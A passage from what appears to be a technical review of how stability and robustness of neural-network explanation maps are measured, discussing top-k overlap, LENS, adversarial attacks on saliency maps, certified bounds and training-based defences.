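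Thresholding also changed how the masks ranked. For each explanation method, Karagoz and colleagues ranked four forms of mask by how well they matched the map, once with the full scores and once with only the top 10 per cent of pixels. The average Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.67 for the 2D shapes, 0.42 for both the 3D shapes and the MRI slices, and −0.17 for the CT scans. The best-matching mask changed for one of the four methods on the 2D shapes, one on the MRI slices, two on the 3D shapes and three on the CT scans. Each tau is imprecise because it compares rankings of only four masks, and only 50 of the CT scans had masks. But the best match changed often enough to matter to anyone choosing an evaluation.

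### Whole curves and a common grid

Karagoz and colleagues recommend reporting how stable a score is across thresholds. For two explanation maps, this means plotting overlap against k, ideally with the chance level on the same graph. Readers can then see whether which of two methods scores higher depends on k, as it does for the reversed background and the shifts.

Averaging the curve into one score still requires choosing a range of k. Overlap averaged over k = 1 to 5 is 0.87 for the reversed background and 0.13 for the near shift, but over all 25 values it is 0.61 and 0.71, which reverses their order. The range should therefore depend on how people will use the explanation. For example, overlap at high k is irrelevant if a doctor looks at one spot.

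Comparisons between methods with different resolutions also need a common grid. For Grad-CAM and simple gradients on ResNet50, the researcher can average the gradient scores over the same 7 by 7 cells. This averaging can greatly change the overlap score. Suppose two gradient maps have an expected score of 1 at every pixel in the same cell and 0 elsewhere, with independent noise of standard deviation 5 at each pixel. Their top-1000 overlap at full resolution is about 0.02, which is about chance level. Averaging the 1,024 pixels in each cell reduces the noise's standard deviation to 5/32, or about 0.16, so the same cell almost always ranks first in both maps.

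The researcher still has to decide how to handle signs before averaging, because positive and negative gradients within a cell cancel. The coarse grid also misses shifts within a cell, which can be up to 31 pixels in each direction. Such shifts hardly matter when checking whether a classifier relied on the dog or the background, but they could misplace a biopsy guided by the map.

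## What a low score shows about fragility

The claim that explanation maps are fragile rests largely on experiments in which a tiny change to an image altered its map. Ghorbani and colleagues ran the best-known ones in 2017 and published them at a conference in 2019. They used simple gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT to map 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet had labelled correctly. They then altered the photographs too slightly for a person to notice, and compared the maps before and after with top-1000 overlap and Spearman's rho.

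They compared three attacks with a baseline of random-sign perturbation. The top-k attack is aimed at the highest-scoring pixels, the centre-of-mass attack at displacing the whole map, and the targeted attack at concentrating importance in a region the attacker chooses.

All the altered photographs kept their predicted label, and the network's confidence hardly changed. The top-k and centre-of-mass attacks lowered both metrics much further than random signs did. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack. The targeted attack has no averages because it needs a different region in every photograph. In one example, it moved the high scores from a trailer truck to the cloud above.

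Ghorbani and colleagues call an interpretation fragile if an indistinguishable image with the same predicted label can have a substantially different one. Readers usually take the word to mean more, namely that they should not trust the explanation. To get from a low score to that conclusion, one has to assume that:

1. the score fell further than harmless noise would have made it fall,
2. the change in the map matters to the person using it, and
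3. the explanation should have stayed the same.

### Is the fall larger than noise would cause?

On ImageNet it is, but noise alone accounts for most of the fall. The table shows the averages that Kamath and colleagues report for integrated gradients on ordinarily trained networks:

| Images | Random signs | Top-k attack | Centre-of-mass attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
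| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Flower photographs | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

On ImageNet, the top-k attack lowers the overlap from 1 to 0.05, and noise causes a drop 73 per cent as large. An overlap of 0.4 would be strong evidence of an attack on the flower photographs, but on ImageNet it would be higher than the average for noise. On Fashion-MNIST, the centre-of-mass attack leaves a slightly higher overlap than random signs do. A low overlap is therefore hard to interpret without a noise baseline for the same images, network and method.

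Ghorbani and colleagues explain the strength of attacks partly by the large number of pixels. In their simplest model, the class score is g(w·x), a weighted sum of the pixel values x that passes through a curved function g. A small change δ in the image then changes each gradient score by approximately the fraction

(w·δ) × g″ / g′

where g′ and g″ are the slope and curvature of g. Suppose there are n weights, all of size c, and each pixel value moves by ε. If an attacker matches the direction of every change to the sign of its weight, all the contributions add up and w·δ is εnc. Random signs mostly cancel out and typically give only ε√n × c. A colour image of 227 by 227 pixels has 154,587 values, so the attack would be about 390 times as strong as noise.

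This model cannot explain the low overlaps, however. Every gradient score changes by the same fraction, so the pixels keep their order, and both overlap and rho would be 1. To reorder the pixels, a network needs at least two units with different weights, so that their shares of the gradient can change by different amounts.

The choice of baseline also matters. Kamath and colleagues compared fresh random signs for every image with one fixed random pattern for all images:

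| Images | Overlap, fresh signs | Overlap, fixed pattern | rho, fresh signs | rho, fixed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Traffic signs | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Flower photographs | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

They conclude that a single fixed pattern can sometimes be a more effective attack than fresh noise. But if the fixed pattern comes from the same random process as the fresh ones, both must give the same average overlap across many patterns. A particular pattern can be stronger or weaker, as it was here. The 0.16 gap on MNIST therefore mainly suggests that patterns differ a lot in their effect, and that a baseline should include several of them.

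Random-sign noise may not be harmless either. On MNIST, it changes each pixel by 0.3, or 77 of 255 grey levels, which is easy to see. On photographs, the limit was 8 levels, but random signs move every pixel by that full amount. Their typical size (root mean square) is therefore 8, compared with only 4.6 for noise spread evenly between −8 and 8. Before calling the noise harmless, a researcher should at least check that the network's confidence stays the same.

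Ghorbani and colleagues take the low overlap under noise to show that the importance scores of individual pixels are sensitive even to random changes, while Kamath and colleagues think it shows that the metric is too strict. They can both be right. The same noise hardly changed the overall shape of the maps, which suggests that the top pixels changed but mostly stayed in the same parts of the picture. That would be a problem for someone reading individual pixels, but not for someone looking for the important region. If noise did move the important region, the explanation would be more fragile than the attacks suggest, because no attacker would be needed to change it.

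Noise and attack are much easier to tell apart with influence functions, which score training images by how much they affected a prediction. Ghorbani and colleagues also tested these, using 200 test images of roses and sunflowers and 1,000 training images. Random changes lowered the rank correlation of the training images only to about 0.8. The attack lowered it to around zero, a fall too large for noise to explain, and on average only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five.

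### Does the change matter to a person?

The preference of Ghorbani and colleagues for centre-of-mass shift rests on example heatmaps rather than on ratings from viewers. Kamath and colleagues did ask people. Each question in their survey had a flower photograph and two integrated-gradients maps, usually one from the original photograph and one from an altered copy, without saying which was which. Participants chose one of five answers:

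| Answer | How the survey counted it |
|---|---|
| Both maps are similar and explain the image well | For LENS |
| Both explain the image well but are dissimilar | For LENS |
| Only the original's map explains it well, and the other is different | For top-k overlap |
| Only the altered image's map explains it well, and the other is different | For LENS |
| Neither explains the image well | Left out |

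The paper's headline result of 70 per cent for 3-LENS depends on this grouping, which is hard to defend. Someone who calls the maps dissimilar agrees with a low overlap, not with a high LENS score, and so does someone who prefers the altered image's map and calls the other one different. Only people who gave the first answer judged the maps to be similar. In one question, where overlap was 0.36 and 3-LENS precision was 0.88, more than half of the answers counted for LENS came from people who preferred the altered image's map and so had noticed a difference.

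The more detailed results do not favour either metric:

| Change to the photograph | Top-1000 overlap | 3-LENS precision | Answers counted for LENS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k attack, first result | 0.34 | 0.93 | 70% |
| Top-k attack, second result | 0.08 | 0.52 | 81% |
| Random signs | 0.36 | 0.80 | 94% |

The row with the highest LENS score has the lowest share in the last column. If these answers measured how similar the maps looked, and LENS captured that, the share should rise with the score. Overlap doesn't track the share any better, since it is almost the same in the first and third rows while the share rises from 70 to 94 per cent. The survey was also probably small, as the percentages would fit 19 of 27, 22 of 27 and 29 of 31 answers. With 27 answers, a share of 70 per cent has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 52 to 84 per cent.

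One example in the same paper counts against LENS. Kamath and colleagues write that a digit's map looked less like the original after a fixed random pattern than after fresh noise, but 1-LENS was 1.00 for the fixed pattern and 0.99 for the fresh noise. Nearly every top pixel was close to a match in both cases, so both scores were near the maximum and could hardly reflect the difference the researchers saw.

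Maps that look similar can also differ in how useful they are. Dawoud, Samek and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods*, measured usefulness with a recognition game. Participants saw an almost black image, and the website uncovered its pixels in 15 steps, starting with the most important according to an explanation map. They had one minute to name the object. The 76 people who registered completed 3,836 rounds with 102 images.

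Three of the four sources of maps were explanation methods: LRP, occlusion (which covers patches of the image and records how far the model's confidence drops) and ProtoPNet (a network that compares parts of an image with learned examples). The fourth was ClickMe, a game in which people had marked the parts of an image that help to recognise it.

| Source of the map | Rounds with a correct answer | Average number of pixels uncovered | Rank correlation with the ClickMe map |
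|---|---|---|---|
| ClickMe | 81% | 3,007 | – |
| LRP | 84% | 3,332 | Mostly weak and positive |
| Occlusion | 75% | 3,146 | Often near zero or slightly negative |
| ProtoPNet | 88% | 4,662 | Often near zero or slightly negative |

A map can therefore have almost no rank correlation with another and still help people recognise the object about as well. People can recognise a horse, for example, from either its head or its legs. ProtoPNet's high rate is partly due to it uncovering more pixels, but that explanation does not apply to occlusion.

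For this task, a low rank correlation is little help in predicting whether a person would notice any difference in usefulness. It might be much more informative for a biopsy, where two maps that point to different parts of the tissue are not interchangeable. Whether a change matters depends on the decision the map is used to make. A good way to compare metrics would therefore be to give people pairs of maps and a concrete task, ask whether they would act differently depending on the map, and check which metric best predicts their answers.

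### Should the explanation have stayed the same?

Ghorbani and colleagues consider the network fragile, and point out that their results do not show that the explanation methods are broken. A gradient can be correct both before and after the change, as with the flat function in the first section.

This is right about gradients, but it is only part of the answer. Suppose a model outputs the larger of two inputs, a and b. For the inputs (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00), the output is exactly 1.00 both times. Three methods explain it as follows, with (0, 0) as the baseline where one is needed:

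| Method | Scores for (1.00, 0.99) | Scores for (0.99, 1.00) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple gradients | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Integrated gradients | (1.00, 0) | (0, 1.00) |
| SHAP | (0.505, 0.495) | (0.495, 0.505) |

SHAP averages what an input adds to the output when it comes first and when it comes second. For the first pair, a adds 1.00 if it comes first and 0.01 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 0.505.

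All three methods are correct by their own definitions, and top-1 overlap is 0 for all of them. But the gradient maps have nothing in common, while the SHAP maps have a cosine similarity of 0.9998. The model's output is stable here, but its slope is not, so how much the explanation changes depends on whether the method reports the slope or divides the output between the inputs. The low overlap therefore reflects the method as well as the network. Someone who wants to know which input decided the result may prefer the gradient's answer, even though it flips, and someone who wants to know which inputs support the result may prefer SHAP's.

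Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, describe precisely how the network contributes to this fragility. Like Ghorbani and colleagues, they alter the image, not the network, but they aim to produce a particular map. In each run, they took two random ImageNet photographs and altered one so that its map resembled the other's, with changes so slight that the photograph looked the same. In one example, the new map contains the words "this explanation was manipulated".

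"Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame" tests attacks on six explanation methods, including integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and LRP, using 100 images for each method and the classifier VGG-16. An attack succeeds if the new map is close to the target map, the change to the image is imperceptible and the network's output stays nearly constant. The new maps closely resembled their targets on SSIM, Pearson correlation and mean squared distance. Every label stayed the same, and the vector of class probabilities typically changed by only about 0.001.

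When an attack tries to make one image's map resemble another's, a high score between the two maps indicates success. This evidence is stronger in one respect, because noise can easily lower the overlap with the original map but is very unlikely to turn a dog's map into a cat's. The baseline is the similarity between the two maps before the attack, since maps of unrelated photographs may already resemble each other if both objects are in the middle.

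Dombrowski and colleagues explain their results by the shape of the set of images for which the network's output is the same. In the model with two inputs, the points with an output of 1 form two straight lines that meet at a corner at (1, 1). The gradient is always at right angles to this set, so it turns by 90 degrees at the corner. For smooth networks, they prove that

change in gradient direction ≤ largest curvature × distance

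where the distance runs along the set of images with equal output. Networks with ReLU units have corners like the one in the example, where the curvature is infinite and the limit disappears. The formal result covers only gradients, although the attack also worked on methods such as LRP.

They conclude that the network's curvature is an important cause of the vulnerability. But they also found that smoothing only the explanation process, without changing the network, made the maps harder to manipulate. This again suggests that the explanation method is part of the cause.

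Keeping the output constant is a stricter condition than keeping the label constant, but the correct explanation can still change. In the two-input model, the output stays constant although a different input decides it each time. To find out whether a new map is wrong, a researcher would need to test the network on the altered image, for example by covering the regions that each map marks as important. The new map is misleading if covering the original region still lowers the class score most. If covering the newly highlighted region has the larger effect, the network did change which part of the image it uses.

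### Attacks that change the model

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, ran a test of this kind, although their attack changes the model instead of the image. In their example, a developer's income-prediction model relies on race and sex. The developer leaves the bias in place and retrains the model so that its explanations no longer show it, while accuracy stays almost the same. A regulator who receives only the retrained model has no original map to compare with, so no similarity metric can reveal the change.

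"Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation" retrains three ImageNet classifiers to change their explanation maps in four ways. Location fooling aims to make the map highlight the border of every photograph, top-k fooling to stop it highlighting the pixels that were originally most important, and centre-of-mass fooling to move its centre. Active fooling aims to swap the maps for two classes, African elephant and fire engine, in images that contain both. Top-1 accuracy fell by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points. Predictions for individual photographs may still have changed, because two models with similar accuracy can make different mistakes.

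Heo and colleagues report how often each manipulation met a threshold that they had chosen from experience. The table gives the results for Grad-CAM when the retraining targeted Grad-CAM, using 10,000 photographs:

| Manipulation | Criterion for success | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Mean squared distance from the desired map is at most 0.2 | 89% | 97% | 82% |
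| Top-k | Absolute scores of the originally important pixels add up to at most 0.3 | 96% | 99.9% | 98% |
| Centre of mass | Centre moves by at least 0.1 of the image diagonal | 81% | 67% | 73% |

The rates depend on these thresholds. The diagonal of a 7 by 7 Grad-CAM map is 9.9 cells long, so moving the whole map by one cell counts as a success under the last criterion. The near shift of the example map would also count, because it moves the centre by 0.89 pixels and the diagonal is 7.07 pixels long.

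Active fooling has a stricter criterion. The new map for one class must have a rho at least 0.5 higher with the other class's original map than with its own class's original map. On 200 test images, retraining against LRP met this criterion in about 95 per cent of cases on VGG19, about a third on ResNet50 and none on DenseNet121. Heo and colleagues suggest that the threshold may partly explain the DenseNet121 result, because some of that model's maps had visibly changed.

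They then tested whether the retrained model relied on different pixels, as its new maps suggested. For DenseNet121 after top-k fooling of Grad-CAM, they perturbed the pixels of 10,000 photographs in order of importance and measured how much the predictions degraded. Following the original maps' order degraded the predictions of the original and retrained models almost equally. Following the new maps' order degraded both models' predictions less than a random order did. The retrained model apparently still relied on much the same pixels as before, while its new maps highlighted others.

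This is the best evidence in these experiments that an explanation changed when it should have stayed the same. It covers only one combination of model, method and manipulation, and perturbed photographs can make a network behave unusually. But there is further support from retraining that targeted Grad-CAM on ResNet50, which by the corresponding success criteria fooled LRP in at most 5.3 per cent of cases and simple gradients in at most 0.3 per cent. If the model had begun to use different parts of the picture, the explanations from those two methods should probably have changed more often. Retraining against LRP on the same network gives weaker support, because it also fooled Grad-CAM in 42 to 66 per cent of cases.

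*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) gives a theoretical reason why such manipulation is possible. Real data usually fill only a small part of the input space, and a model's slopes in directions that lead out of this part can take any value without changing its output on real data. For example, if two input features a and b are always equal in practice, the models a and 10b − 9a give the same output for every real case, but their gradient maps are (1, 0) and (−9, 10).

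Both maps correctly describe their models, because the models would behave very differently if a and b ever diverged. Given the same low similarity score, a regulator who cares only about real applicants might say that the explanation should have stayed the same, while an engineer who worries about unusual inputs would want to see the difference.

### What a low score supports after these checks

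The conclusion a researcher can draw depends on which of the assumptions hold:

| What the researcher has established | What the low score supports |
|---|---|
| Only the score | The maps differ by this metric |
| The fall is larger than under comparable noise | The attack does something to the map that noise does not |
| The change also affects the decision that a person makes from the map | An attacker can influence that decision through the explanation |
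| The model also relies on the same features before and after | The explanation misrepresents the model in at least one of the two cases |

The comparison with noise is necessary only for claims about attacks. If ordinary noise changes a person's decision while the model relies on the same features, the explanation is unreliable even without an attacker.

For integrated gradients on SqueezeNet, the evidence supports roughly the first two rows. The attacks lowered the overlap far below its value under noise and, judging by the 3-LENS scores, moved most of the top pixels by more than three pixels. This would probably matter to someone who uses the map to choose a precise location, although the survey of flower maps is too weak to confirm it. The scores do not show that integrated gradients misrepresents SqueezeNet, because they don't measure which pixels the network relied on in the altered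 photographs.

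## What a high score shows about robustness

Suppose a researcher slightly alters a few hundred images, finds an average top-k overlap of 0.9, and calls the explanations robust. This conclusion depends on assumptions that the score alone does not establish: that no other alteration of the same size would have lowered the overlap much further, that the method would have returned a different map if the model had begun to use different features, and that few images fall far below the average. For methods that use random sampling, it also depends on a second run producing much the same map.

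### Attacks aimed at a different metric

An attack searches for a damaging change to the image, and a better search might find a worse one. This matters most when the attack targets one metric and the researcher reports another. On the example map, an algorithm that minimises top-3 overlap has nothing to gain from moving the bar more than one pixel, because the near shift already reduces the overlap to 0. After that shift, 1-LENS would still be 1, because it also counts neighbouring pixels as matches. If an equally small change to the image could have produced the far shift, 1-LENS could have been 0.

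Kamath and colleagues write that the top-k attack is not a threat to integrated gradients when they measure its effect by 1-LENS precision, which stayed above 0.9 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. But that attack was not designed to lower 1-LENS, so they built one that was and ran it on these two datasets and the flower photographs. To their surprise, it did less damage than the original attack, even by 1-LENS precision, so it must have missed changes that the original attack had found. They conclude that attacks on LENS may require fundamentally different ideas. The high scores therefore don't show how low LENS could go under a better attack.

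One likely difficulty in attacking LENS directly is that it counts pixels, and most tiny changes to an image leave the count unchanged, so an attack has to optimize some smoother quantity. The top-k attack lowers the combined score of k pixels, but with w = 1 the windows around those pixels can contain up to 9k pixels.

A researcher can at least run several attacks and report the lowest score for each metric. In the SqueezeNet results described earlier, the metric determined which attack looked stronger.

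Some explanation methods are hard to attack because they have no useful gradients to guide the search. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019) propose one, Sparsified SmoothGrad, in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*. It computes gradients for many noisy copies of an image, sets the largest scores in each map to 1 and the rest to 0, and averages the results. To attack it, they had to use a relaxed version and a separately trained network with smoother units. The relaxed version was much more robust to the attack than SmoothGrad and about as robust as a variant that averages squared gradients. Some of its advantage over SmoothGrad could come from a less effective search rather than greater robustness.

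### Maps that cannot change

A method that returns the same map for every input looks perfectly stable. An edge detector looks almost as stable, because slight noise hardly moves the outlines in a photograph.

Even a recent metric has this problem. Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, explain a language model's verdicts on film reviews with SHAP and compare reviews that have the same label. Their explanation stability score is

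ESS = (1/N) × Σ cos(aᵢ, bᵢ)

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the SHAP vectors of the i-th pair of reviews and N is the number of pairs. They take a value near 1 to mean that the model reliably follows the same reasoning. But if every review had the same explanation c, each pair would score cos(c, c) = 1, so the ESS would also be 1.

An explanation method can also score high if part of its output is the same for every input. Suppose the informative parts of two explanations are orthogonal vectors of length 1, and the method adds to both the same vector of length b, which is orthogonal to each of them. The cosine similarity of the two explanations is then b² / (1 + b²), which is 0.9 when b = 3.

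A faithful explanation can score badly. If each vector entry represents a position in the text, ESS compares the second word of one review with the second word of another. A model might correctly rely on "great" as the second word of one review and "superb" as the fifth word of the other, and the two explanations would score 0.

Sakib and colleagues also compute the score after replacing words with synonyms. According to their algorithm, the score then compares the paraphrased reviews with each other, not with their originals, so it could stay the same even if paraphrasing changed all the explanations in the same way.

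Alongside ESS, they report a measure of faithfulness, which is how far the predicted class's probability falls on average when they mask the five words with the largest SHAP values. An explanation that always marks the first five words should do poorly on this measure. But five words are more than a quarter of a 19-word sentence, so masking any five may lower the probability. The fall is easier to interpret when compared with the fall from masking five random words.

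Tan (2023), in *The Generalizability of Explanations*, tries to exclude constant maps directly. The method trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and builds an output of the same size from the compressed version, to predict explanation maps from MNIST digits. Erratic maps are hard to predict, which counts against a method. Constant maps are the easiest to predict, so Tan also calculates

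average rho between maps of the same digit − average rho between maps of different digits

For a constant map with at least two different scores, this is 1 − 1 = 0.

One experiment shows why the subtraction is necessary. LIME estimates its scores from randomly altered copies of the input, and with only 10 copies its maps were so noisy that the autoencoder learned almost nothing. The maps the autoencoder predicted had a rho of just 0.02 with the real ones. Yet its predicted maps for different digits had an average rho of 0.46 with each other, about the same as predicted maps for the same digit.

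However, an edge detector would probably pass this check, because the outlines of two 3s are usually more alike than those of a 3 and a 7, whatever model classifies them. To detect this problem, a researcher needs a test that uses the model, such as deleting the highlighted pixels or randomising the weights.

### What smoothing costs

A method can also become more stable by reporting less detail about the model. The function from the first section has a slope of 1 up to x = 1 and a slope of 0 after that. Suppose we average the slope over all points within a radius r of the input:

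| Radius r | Change in the score between x = 0.99 and x = 1.01 | Score at x = 1.01 | Score at x = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no averaging) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.20 |

The largest radius makes the explanation 50 times as stable across the bend. It also gives a score of 0.20 at x = 1.3, where a small change in x doesn't affect the output. This is an error if the score is meant to describe the model at that point, but not if it is meant to describe the neighbourhood.

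Making an explanation map more stable need not lower every measure of its faithfulness. Wang and Kong tested smoothed integrated gradients with GridPG, which places several images in a grid and measures how much of the positive score falls on the image of the right class. On 5,000 ImageNet examples, plain integrated gradients scored 0.402 and two smoothed versions scored 0.409 and 0.411, so smoothing didn't reduce faithfulness by this measure. But GridPG only tests whether the scores are on the right image, so a map could lose a lot of detail within that image without scoring worse. As noted earlier, averaging can also lower max-sensitivity without increasing infidelity, under certain conditions. Whether there is a trade-off seems to depend on how faithfulness is measured.

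### Averages and the worst case

If 95 images have an overlap of 0.95 and five have an overlap of 0, the average is 0.90. In general, if the average is m, the share of images with an overlap below t can be as high as about

(1 − m) / (1 − t)

If the average overlap is 0.90, up to 20 per cent of the images could have an overlap below 0.5. On the flower photographs, Kamath and colleagues report an average overlap of 0.903 under random-sign perturbation for a network trained to resist adversarial images. With that average, up to 26 of the 136 test photographs could have an overlap below 0.5. A histogram or the fifth percentile would show whether many photographs had low overlap, without further experiments.

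There is also a worst case for each image, because different changes of the same size do different amounts of damage. Levine and colleagues define it as the lowest overlap that any change of L2 length ρ or less can produce. Finding it exactly is probably impossible for most modern networks, so they prove a lower limit, called a certificate. Together with an attack, it gives a range:

certified overlap ≤ worst-case overlap ≤ overlap after an attack

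### A certificate for top-k overlap

The certificate of Levine and colleagues applies to smoothed maps. They scale each map's scores to lie between 0 and 1 and average the maps of many copies of the image with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ. Let h[i] be the i-th highest score in the averaged map, and let Φ be the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the probability that a standard normal variable is below a given value. At least i of the top K features stay in the top K if

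Φ(Φ⁻¹(h[i]) − 2ρ/σ) ≥ h[2K − i]

This holds because averaging limits how fast a score can change. On the scale of Φ⁻¹, no score can move by more than ρ/σ, so two features more than 2ρ/σ apart cannot swap places. If fewer than i of the original top K remained, a feature from the original top i would have to fall behind one that originally ranked below place 2K − i, which the condition rules out.

Suppose the example map, divided by 9, were such an averaged map, and take K = 6. For i = 3, the condition compares the weakest pixel of the bar with the ninth-highest pixel and holds for changes up to 1.42σ. For i = 4, it compares two background pixels and holds only up to 0.04σ. We could therefore be sure that three of the top six pixels would stay in the top six under fairly large changes, but that four would stay only under tiny changes.

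In practice, researchers average a limited number of copies, which adds a sampling error of up to

c = √(ln(2n / (1 − p)) / (2q))

where n is the number of scores, q is the number of copies and p is the probability with which the certificate holds. For an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 colour values and p = 0.95, the usual 50 copies give c = 0.395. Two scores would then have to differ by at least 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 8,192 copies, c falls to 0.031, but even then the certificates for ordinary SmoothGrad were too weak to be useful. This is why Levine and colleagues developed the sparsified version.

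Their ImageNet certificates set K to 20 per cent of all values, so the chance level is 0.2. They plot the guarantee that 60 per cent of the images reached, so the other 40 per cent had weaker guarantees.

These certificates cover only very small changes. The limit is an L2 length of ρ = 0.03 when pixel values run from 0 to 1, and changing 58 of the 150,528 values by one grey level each nearly reaches that limit. Random-sign perturbation by 8 grey levels, the usual noise baseline on ImageNet, has an L2 length of about 12, or 400 times the limit. The certificate also applies only to the smoothed map, so it doesn't help someone who uses ordinary gradients.

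### A bound on cosine similarity

Wang and Kong give a bound for cosine similarity. They average the map over points drawn uniformly from a ball of radius r around the image. If the image changes by at most ε, its ball moves by at most ε, and only the parts that the old and new balls do not share can make the two averages differ. They claim that the cosine similarity between the averaged maps is at least

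T = ‖h‖ / √(‖h‖² + M² × V_U² / V_S²)

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the original averaged map, M is an upper bound on the unsmoothed map, V_S is the volume of one ball, and V_U is the volume that lies in one ball but not in both. The table shows T for integrated gradients on MNIST, for an ordinary network and two networks trained to have stable maps:

| Training | ε = 0.5, r = 0.5 | ε = 0.5, r = 3.5 | ε = 1, r = 3.5 |
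|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| IG-NORM | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| IGR | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.54 |

For an ordinary network on ImageNet, T is between 0.26 and 0.30 for ε = 0.5 and between 0.18 and 0.20 for ε = 2. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, even ε = 2 is a sixth as long as the usual random-sign perturbation.

The guarantee may not hold. M × V_U / V_S limits how far the averaged map can shift, and T is the cosine between the original and shifted maps when a shift of that length is at right angles to the original. A shift that also points partly backwards would lower the cosine further. When T is below 0.71, the allowed shift is longer than the original map, so the new map could even point in the opposite direction. All the published values of T are below 0.71, so the limit on the shift's length is not enough to guarantee them.

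The published values of T are also hard to reconcile with the volumes of the balls. In a space with many dimensions, two balls share little of their volume even if their centres are close. On MNIST with r = 3.5 and ε = 0.5, they share less than 5 per cent. On ImageNet they share practically nothing at any published setting, so V_U / V_S is always 2 and T should not depend on ε. Yet for r = 1, T falls from 0.26 to 0.18 when ε doubles. Perhaps the two values come from different images.

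Wang and Kong checked the MNIST bounds by attacking every test image 20 times, for a total of 200,000 attacked images per setting. None of the similarities fell below the bound. This is good evidence that the attack cannot break the bound, but it can't replace a proof, since the attack may have missed the worst case.

### When the method itself is random

LIME and some versions of SHAP estimate their scores from random samples, so their maps can differ between runs even if the input and the model stay the same. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, published in August 2026, measures whether this variation is large enough to change the order of the features. It runs each method 50 times on the same input, estimates the distribution of each feature's scores, and computes a distance between the distributions p and q of two features:

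d = 1 − ∫min(p, q) / ∫max(p, q)

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. If both are normal with standard deviation σ and their means are Δ apart, then

d = (2Φ(z) − 1) / Φ(z), with z = Δ / (2σ)

The last column of the table adds the probability that a single run puts the two features in the wrong order, assuming that their errors are independent:

| Gap between the means | d | Wrong order in a single run |
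|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| σ | 0.55 | 24% |
| 2σ | 0.81 | 8% |
| 4σ | 0.98 | 0.2% |

The paper then finds the largest k for which all the top k features are at least a chosen distance apart. Using 50 inputs from each of four tabular datasets, it compares LIME, SHAP, random scores and DiCE, a method based on examples that would change the prediction. For a random forest, SHAP's k was at least as high as LIME's for every input on two datasets, and for 74 and 96 per cent of inputs on the other two. On a mobile phone dataset, random scores did at least as well as DiCE for 82 per cent of inputs.

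A high k shows only that the order among the top k features is reliable, and another feature could still replace one of them in the next run. Suppose sampling adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every score in the example map. The three pixels of the bar and the strongest background pixel (0.22) have scores that are all far apart, so k is 4. But the next pixel scores 0.21 and overtakes the fourth in about a quarter of runs, which would change the top-4 overlap. A map that is always the same and has no ties would get the highest possible k.

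Variation between runs also limits how similar two maps can be after a change to the input. Let V be the variance of the underlying scores across the features and N the variance that sampling adds. The Pearson correlation between two independent runs on the same input is then about

V / (V + N)

If two runs of an explanation method on the same input produce maps that correlate at 0.8, even a perturbation that leaves the underlying explanation unchanged will produce a correlation of about 0.8. A perturbation that lowers the underlying correlation to 0.9 will produce about 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Averaging five runs for each map would raise the highest expected correlation from 0.8 to about 0.95.

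A score far above this limit may mean that the researcher used the same random seed for both maps. The maps then share much of their sampling error, which no longer lowers the correlation. Using one seed is a sensible way to isolate the effect of the perturbation, but the score can be close to 1 even if running the method with different seeds would produce maps that correlate at only 0.8. Researchers should therefore also report the similarity between runs with different seeds.

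### How researchers have judged defences

Most defences against attacks on explanations change how the model is trained. In 2019, Jiefeng Chen and four co-authors proposed adding a penalty that grows when a small change to the image alters its integrated gradients. The two versions are called IG-NORM and IG-SUM-NORM. Kamath and colleagues compared the second with ordinary adversarial training, which shows the network images altered to mislead its predictions and does not look at explanations at all. After the top-k attack, the average overlaps for integrated gradients were:

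| Images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | IG-SUM-NORM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Flower photographs | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

Both kinds of training help, but the penalty on explanations adds little to ordinary adversarial training except on MNIST. Wang and Kong found much the same for IG-NORM on CIFAR-10, where they attacked integrated gradients and measured the overlap and Kendall's tau:

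| Training | Top-k overlap | tau |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| TRADES (adversarial training) | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| IG-NORM | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| IGR | 0.84 | 0.78 |

IGR, their own method, penalises a fall in the cosine similarity between maps. Its lead is large, but a cosine term in their earlier paper made almost no difference to tau on the same dataset. The setups may differ in several ways, so the size of IGR's advantage is uncertain.

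Combining two defences can also give lower scores than using one. Smoothing the maps raised both scores for the ordinary network, but for the IG-NORM network it lowered the overlap from 0.71 to 0.67 and tau from 0.51 to 0.45.

Levine and colleagues are more sceptical about adversarial training. On MNIST, the training raised the overlap of gradient maps after an attack only from 0.573 to 0.585, and they conclude that protecting predictions does not protect explanations. Their attack, explanation method and k all differ from those of Kamath and colleagues, whose gain on MNIST was also modest. Levine and colleagues reached an overlap above 0.8 when they trained the network against attacks on its explanations.

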